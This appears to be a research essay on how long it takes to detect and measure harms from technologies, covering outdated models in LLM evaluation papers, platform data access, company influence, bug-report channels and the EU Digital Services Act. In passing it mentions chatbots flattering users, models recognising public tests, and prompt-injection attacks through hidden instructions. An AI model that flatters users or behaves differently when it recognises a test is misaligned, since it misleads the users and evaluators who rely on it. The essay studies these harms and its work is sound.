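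Some of the earlier increase was unavoidable, because chatbots of this kind were new in 2023 and hardly anyone could have tested a three-year-old one. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 5,775 medical publications that named a model. The mean time from the newest model's release to publication rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. They estimated that the mean would have reached about 33 months if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023. Switching to newer models therefore offset a little over half of the increase that ageing models would have caused.

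Bin Tareaf and colleagues also measured the delay in model generations. Randomised trials, which usually give the strongest evidence about medical treatments, tested models an average of 2.8 generations behind the newest, compared with 1.7 for preprints. However, they could place only 58 trials on this scale.

Newer models also stay in scientific use for less time. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. With each later year of release, models reached peak use in research in 27% less time, and their lifespan in research was 23% shorter. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have less than half its lifespan (0.77³ ≈ 0.46). A study that took a third of the earlier model's lifespan would take almost three quarters of the later one's.

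Truncation could produce the same pattern, because a model released last year cannot yet have had a long life. Trišović checked for this by excluding models below a minimum age, and the result held. The delay is therefore getting longer when measured in model generations, although it has recently levelled off in days.

### How far the tested models trail the best

*Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor, measures a gap in capability instead of counting releases. They used a language model to screen 112,303 candidate papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 and identify the 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task, such as answering medical questions or writing code, and reported a numerical result.

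The Epoch index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a high score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the score of the best model tested from the score of the best model publicly available on the test date. For example, GPT-4o scores 128.8 in Epoch's list, so a team that tested only GPT-4o on the day GPT-5 came out would have a gap of 21.2 points.

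The gap widened by an average of 4.07 points a year on the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.75 to 4.45. It widened in every field, and it also widened when Gringras and Salahshoor used either of two other capability scales instead. The overall median gap was 10.45 points, but about 17% of the scored papers had tested the best model available. Education papers had the largest median gap of the five fields, at 12.63 points, and papers on scientific reasoning had the smallest, at 3.09.

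The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, which allows a rough conversion into time:

10.45 ÷ 12.5 × 12 ≈ 10 months

The typical paper tested a model that was about ten months behind the best one at the time of the test, and this gap grew by nearly four months a year. By publication, the tested model was usually further behind.

#### How solid is the ten-month figure?

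In the 746 scored papers that stated a test date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about 3.4 months. These papers may come from more careful researchers, and medical papers are over-represented among them. For papers without a test date, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed 180 days between testing and publication, which may be too short. Assuming a full year instead gives an overall median of 3.83 points, close to the figure for papers with known dates. Their evidence that published tests lag behind the best models is strong, but the typical lag could be as short as three months or as long as ten.

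The gap also widened unevenly. The median was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for those from 2024 and 14.01 for those from 2025 onwards. The best available model hardly improved in the year after GPT-4's release, so researchers who tested GPT-4 in that period were still close to the frontier. Many kept using it after much better models had appeared. In 2025 the two most common models in these papers were GPT-4o and the original GPT-4, even though GPT-5 came out that August.

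Even with a constant delay, the gap in points would widen if AI progress sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A researcher who always tested models ten months behind the best would have trailed by 6.7 points in the earlier period and 12.5 in the later one. The reported widening of 4.07 points a year comes to about 12 points over three years, so faster progress might account for roughly half of it. The gap has clearly grown in points, but it has grown less in months, and by an uncertain amount.

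#### Capability is not safety

These papers mostly tested capability, which overlaps with safety when a chatbot gives medical advice. But a widening gap does not show that researchers are slower to notice new harms. The gap may also be smaller for the models people actually use, since not everyone uses the best one. Gringras and Salahshoor planned a comparison with the best reasonably priced models but did not carry it out.

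Outdated tests also weaken some conclusions more than others. A 2023 model's failure to diagnose a disease is weak evidence about what a 2026 model can do, but about half of the abstracts examined in *Frontier Lag* draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Findings about harm can stay relevant for longer. Sharma and colleagues showed in October 2023 that chatbots tended to flatter their users, and 18 months later that result was still a good guide to what went wrong with GPT-4o.

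## What shortens or lengthens the delay?

Researchers measured chatbots' flattery more than two years before OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o, so quicker research would not have prevented that release. Nearly all of the delay over Google Translate's pronouns came before anyone counted them. It therefore helps to ask whether each possible cause affects the time until someone notices a harm, the time until someone measures it, or the time until the developer acts.

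### Noticing a harm

Users often know about a problem before researchers do. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, researchers at Google and the University of Edinburgh tested whether users' posts could serve as an early warning. A language model filtered 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, kept about 575,000 that described harm from AI or distress about it, and sorted them into 47 detailed categories. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a surge of posts from grieving users showed up within days, whereas experts usually take months or years to revise their lists of AI risks.

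Two researchers checked 50 posts that the filter had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Going by the published scores, 15 of the accepted posts did not belong. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts were false positives, although a later sorting step may remove some of them.

The researchers also report that the filter caught 97% of the relevant posts, which is probably too high. Their sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts, but in the full collection the filter rejected about nine in ten. One of the 50 rejected posts in the sample was apparently relevant. At that rate, the filter would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts among the roughly 5 million it rejected, and would have caught only about 80% of all relevant posts. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single post, but sampling equal numbers clearly made the reported figure too high.

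A bigger limitation is that people can only post about harms they recognise. A patient who can't read English won't know that a translation program has changed the doctor's instructions. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. A surge in posts is therefore a first warning that could show researchers where to look, but it doesn't measure how common a harm is.

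Orben and Matias want to collect such warnings more systematically. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, they propose registries where the public can report harms from technology, as people already report polluted rivers and car crashes. They also propose adding information about digital technology to existing records, such as death records. Death records cover everyone, so they could reveal harms to people who never report them.

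Consumer Reports describes a related idea, a "Bad if true" list of harms that would be serious if confirmed. Each harm would move up or down as evidence arrived. Researchers could use the list to choose topics and justify funding applications, and companies would learn of possible problems before regulators acted.

### Access to data

Researchers seem to make their first measurements sooner when data are public, as with Netflix's published ratings, than when they are private, as with YouTube's viewing histories. But access alone doesn't produce research, since anyone could have tested Google Translate's pronouns years before researchers did.

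The delay also depends on what kind of access outside researchers have. They could show that hidden instructions worked on Bing's chatbot just by using it, even though the model was closed. But to measure emotional dependence, they need records of how people use a chatbot over weeks or months, and the companies hold those records.

#### The closure of Twitter's research interface

Until February 2023, anyone could collect up to two million recent tweets a month for free through Twitter's API, an interface that lets a program request data directly, and research institutions could search the entire archive. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) examined whether Twitter enforced its own advertising rules. Partway through the work, the researchers lost both their free access and the data field they used to identify ads.

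Large-scale access to data from Twitter, now called X, now reportedly costs about $42,000 a month, according to *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025). *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) reports that the company also threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the data they already had.

Antisemitic content on Twitter had risen by 61% two weeks after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter*. A few months later, researchers lost the free data that would have let them follow the trend.

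For *RIP Twitter API* (2024), Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues searched eight databases and found 33,306 studies from 2006 to 2024 that used Twitter data. The yearly number grew by a median of 25% until 2023, then fell by 13% after Twitter began charging for access to its data. That was about 30% fewer studies than if growth had continued at 25%.

That figure could be wrong in either direction. The 25% includes Twitter's early boom, and growth would probably have slowed anyway. But Murtfeldt and colleagues point out that much of the 2024 research probably used data collected before the closure, so the full effect may come later.

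A count of papers also doesn't measure the delay. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* cites a survey in which scholars said that 60% of Twitter-based projects had stalled, ended or moved to other platforms. A project that moved may still find a harm quickly, but it can't show what is happening on X.

Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in 2024, as Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. The interfaces platforms now offer researchers leave out some of what users see. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that Meta has restricted access to accounts above a minimum number of followers. Another platform's interface excludes posts by users under 18, which made up only 0.64% of the posts in the study's sample but are the ones someone studying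 teenagers would most need.

#### Europe's right to data

The EU has tried to reopen some of this data by law. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers access (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers request public data directly from the company. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply for private data through national regulators.

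By 19 May 2026, these regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official told Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that nobody had yet obtained any data. Regulators had still not approved any of the requests by mid-September, according to the notes on a conference talk in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. The new right therefore could not have produced any study of private data in its first ten months.

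Researchers applying for platform data must propose research on a systemic risk to the EU, meet formal data-security standards and apply separately for each platform. Regulators may ask several rounds of questions before they consider approval. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) offer later applicants lessons from their own rejected request. Some of the delay may occur because the process is new. The Commission is further along in enforcing access to public data, having fined X and accepted commitments from AliExpress.

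### Company influence over research

Companies can also affect what researchers study and publish. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen without anyone faking a result.

The simplest way to lengthen the delay is to keep findings private. Leaked documents show that Meta's staff worried as early as 2017 about children lying about their ages to use its virtual-reality products. Four employees later told Congress that Meta had deleted or edited evidence of harm to children, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. If the employees are right, fear of regulation delayed research by discouraging staff from collecting the data.

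Funding can have a similar effect. Suppose ten honest researchers disagree about whether social media feeds harm teenagers, and a company funds the three who doubt it. Those three can then publish more, get better jobs and train more students, so their view becomes more prominent even though nobody has changed their mind.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compare the statistical standards in Meta's research. In one study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 10% of the time. Research on possible harm to the 2020 American election used a stricter standard. It found a 2.6% drop in votes for Trump among people who had left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, which was not significant under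 the stricter standard but would have been under the looser one. But such corrections are good practice when a study tests many outcomes, so the contrast is weak evidence that anyone meant to hide an effect.

Company involvement can also speed up research. Company researchers helped produce the first measurement of flattery and the first large experiment on emotional reliance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give good reasons to distrust a record that companies can edit, but they don't estimate how many years of delay this has caused.

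### Tests that anyone can rerun

A public test can cut the delay for the next system to a few days, because researchers don't have to devise a method. WinoMT, for example, let researchers check new translation systems for gender bias.

A standing test can also hide a harm if it measures the wrong thing, as the usual translation scores did with pronouns, or if it leaves out a comparison, as NIST's 2002 facial recognition test did with race. Developers may train their models to do well on a public test, and some models can now recognise such a test. Standing tests are mainly useful for catching known harms when they return, as flattery did in GPT-4o.

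### Press attention and lawsuits

Press attention seems to hurry developers more than researchers. YouTube cut its recommendations of "borderline" videos after press criticism and before most of the research appeared, and the companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their programs while other companies' programs still had high error rates. The effect of publicity is hard to isolate, though, because journalists mostly cover harms that researchers or victims have already described.

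Lawsuits give companies a financial reason to act, and courts can make them hand over internal documents. Strauss and colleagues treat lawsuits as early warnings that could help researchers decide what to study. They cite suits over companion chatbots and teenage self-harm, a subject that few researchers had examined. Although such lawsuits can come before the research, they still come after someone has been hurt.

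Changing a product can also take a very long time. In August 2026, almost 20 years after Facebook introduced News Feed, Meta agreed in a settlement to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers. The multi-billion-dollar settlement still needed a court's approval. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check whether the measures work, now that independent researchers have less data.

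The threat of a lawsuit may lengthen the delay, because a company that never studies a harm has no damaging findings to hand over in court.

### Reporting channels

Someone who finds a flaw in a product needs a way to tell the company. Many software companies publish an address for such reports, and some pay rewards known as bug bounties. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. It found no public channel for reports at 36% of them, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned flaws specific to AI.

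They also compared these policies with the dates of published research. In a model extraction attack, someone sends a model enough questions to build a copy of it from the answers. Researchers published the first such attack in 2016. Seven years later, in 2023, Google and Microsoft became the first companies to state that they accepted reports of these attacks.

The delay was much shorter for prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions, but part of the evidence is unreliable. Piao and colleagues date the first policy on prompt injection, from the software company Asana, to March 2020 in one passage and June 2020 in another. Neither date is plausible, because the term only came into use in September 2022. Seven companies changed their AI policies in 2023, so the delay may well have been short even if Asana is excluded.

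The seven-year figure may also overstate how long companies took to start fixing flaws, because a company can accept a report under general rules that don't mention AI. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt-injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention AI. The figure measures how long companies took to make their position clear, which matters to a researcher deciding whether to report a flaw.

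These channels mostly cover security. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the recorded incidents involving companies in the study, but 5% of the companies accepted reports of these problems. OpenAI's explanation was that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate bugs it can fix directly. This is partly true, since an engineer can repair a login page in an afternoon but can't remove a model's habit of flattery that way. A company could still count the complaints, as Piao and colleagues recommend, and a sudden rise would be a useful warning.

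### Legal duties to test and report

The Digital Services Act also requires the largest services to assess their own risks every year, including risks to children and mental health, and to undergo an independent audit. The Commission can fine platforms that break the rules up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

These duties begin only once a service has about 45 million monthly users in the EU, a tenth of the population. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Its search function alone had 159.1 million users, about 3.5 times the threshold. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. That deadline fell four years after ChatGPT's launch.

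The new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. It is not yet clear how far they extend to the long personal conversations in which dependence develops.

Companies write the risk assessments themselves, and perhaps few people read them. The reports are so long and legalistic that Scott and Jahangir's publication built an AI tool to search them (*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). According to the talk Bruns recorded, it is still somewhat unclear whether the Act has improved matters. A company that must look for harms has less excuse for missing them, but nobody seems to have shown that the assessments reveal harms sooner than outside research does.

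A law can also shorten the delay by postponing deployment. If developers gave outside testers the 20 business days described in the EU's code of practice, more of the safety research would come before release. However, people would wait longer for a product that may turn out to be harmless.

### Acting on weaker evidence

Researchers usually try to establish that a product causes harm before anyone tests a remedy. Orben and Matias propose doing both at once. Suppose parents report that endless video feeds keep teenagers awake. Researchers could test a feed that stops at 11 p.m. without first spending years establishing the cause. If the teenagers slept better, the trial would provide evidence about both the harm and the remedy.

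Orben and Matias would also lower the evidence needed to start such trials to what they call "minimum viable evidence". Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts would set the threshold. It would drop further if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret. Obstruction, which now helps companies resist regulation, would then make trials of possible remedies more likely.

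One objection is that weaker evidence produces more false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 suspected harms are real. The detection rates below are invented, but the pattern holds generally.

| Standard of evidence | Real harms detected (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: detects 60% of real harms and wrongly flags 5% of the rest | 12 | 4 | 25% |
| Weak: detects 90% of real harms and wrongly flags 20% of the rest | 18 | 16 | 47% |

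The weaker standard detects six more real harms but also raises 12 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if each alarm leads to a small trial, but probably not if it leads to a ban. Orben and Matias propose trials, which limits the damage from false alarms, but a newspaper or a politician could easily treat the start of a trial as proof of harm.

Some past alarms look exaggerated, such as the fear that YouTube was radicalising large numbers of ordinary viewers. Remedies can also hurt people, as OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o did. Consumer Reports says that critics accuse it of overreacting when it moves too fast, but that the harm grows while it waits for scientists to agree.

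Penalizing obstruction is also difficult because some companies have good reasons to withhold data, as Netflix's release of its customers' ratings showed. Facebook restricted its interface after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of users through a researcher's app. A panel would have to decide whether a company was protecting its users or itself, and might need to see some of the withheld data to do so.

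### Automated research

AI systems can now do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

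With flattery, for example, a partial remedy appeared eight months after the first measurement, and OpenAI's first fix in ChatGPT came 20 months after that. If agents had found the remedy overnight, they would have saved at most the first eight months, because OpenAI would still have had no release test for flattery.

Agents could save more time on repeated work. They could run existing tests on each new model on the day of its release, so fewer published studies would describe outdated models. They might also greatly shorten the time between the first study of a harm and the tenth. Agents could speed up the analysis of a 28-day experiment on emotional reliance, but they could not shorten the experiment itself.

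Someone also has to decide which harms to study, and models are still poor judges of research proposals. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

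Agents are therefore most useful once someone has defined a harm and found a way to score it. An agent could have counted Google Translate's pronouns in minutes, but it would have helped less there because no one had thought to count them.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

The four technologies differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate what shortens or lengthens the delay. For example, researchers measured bias in GPT-2 within seven months. The delay may have been short because anyone could download the model, because similar tests already existed, because the field had grown or because bias had become a popular subject.

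The causes also affect one another. Press coverage can prompt research, and research that embarrasses a company may prompt it to restrict its data. Researchers prefer platforms with open data, so an open platform may appear to have more problems than a closed one only because more people have looked.

A before-and-after comparison could isolate the effect of access. Facebook restricted its interface in 2018, while Twitter and Reddit kept theirs open until 2023, according to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) and *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* (2024). For almost five years, researchers could therefore study Twitter much more easily than Facebook. The comparison would have three steps:

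1. List the harms that users or journalists first reported on each platform in 2013–2015 and in 2018–2020.
2. Find the share of harms in each group that someone measured within two years. This limit keeps the earlier group's two years before Facebook's change and the later group's before Twitter's.
3. Subtract the change at Twitter from the change at Facebook.

Effect = (Facebook after − Facebook before) − (Twitter after − Twitter before)

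If Facebook's share fell from 60% to 40% while Twitter's rose from 60% to 70%, the estimated effect would be −20 − 10 = −30 percentage points. Subtracting Twitter's change from Facebook's removes the effect of anything that influenced both platforms equally, such as growing interest in online harm.

This estimate would probably be too large, because some researchers who lost Facebook's data would have moved to Twitter and raised its share. The total number of harms measured on both platforms would show whether research had declined or only moved. The 2023 closures make a worse comparison, since Twitter and Reddit closed off their data at about the same time and Musk had just changed how Twitter was run.

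There may also be too few harms to compare. With a dozen harms in each of the four groups, the standard error of the estimate would be about 28 points, almost as large as the effect in the example.
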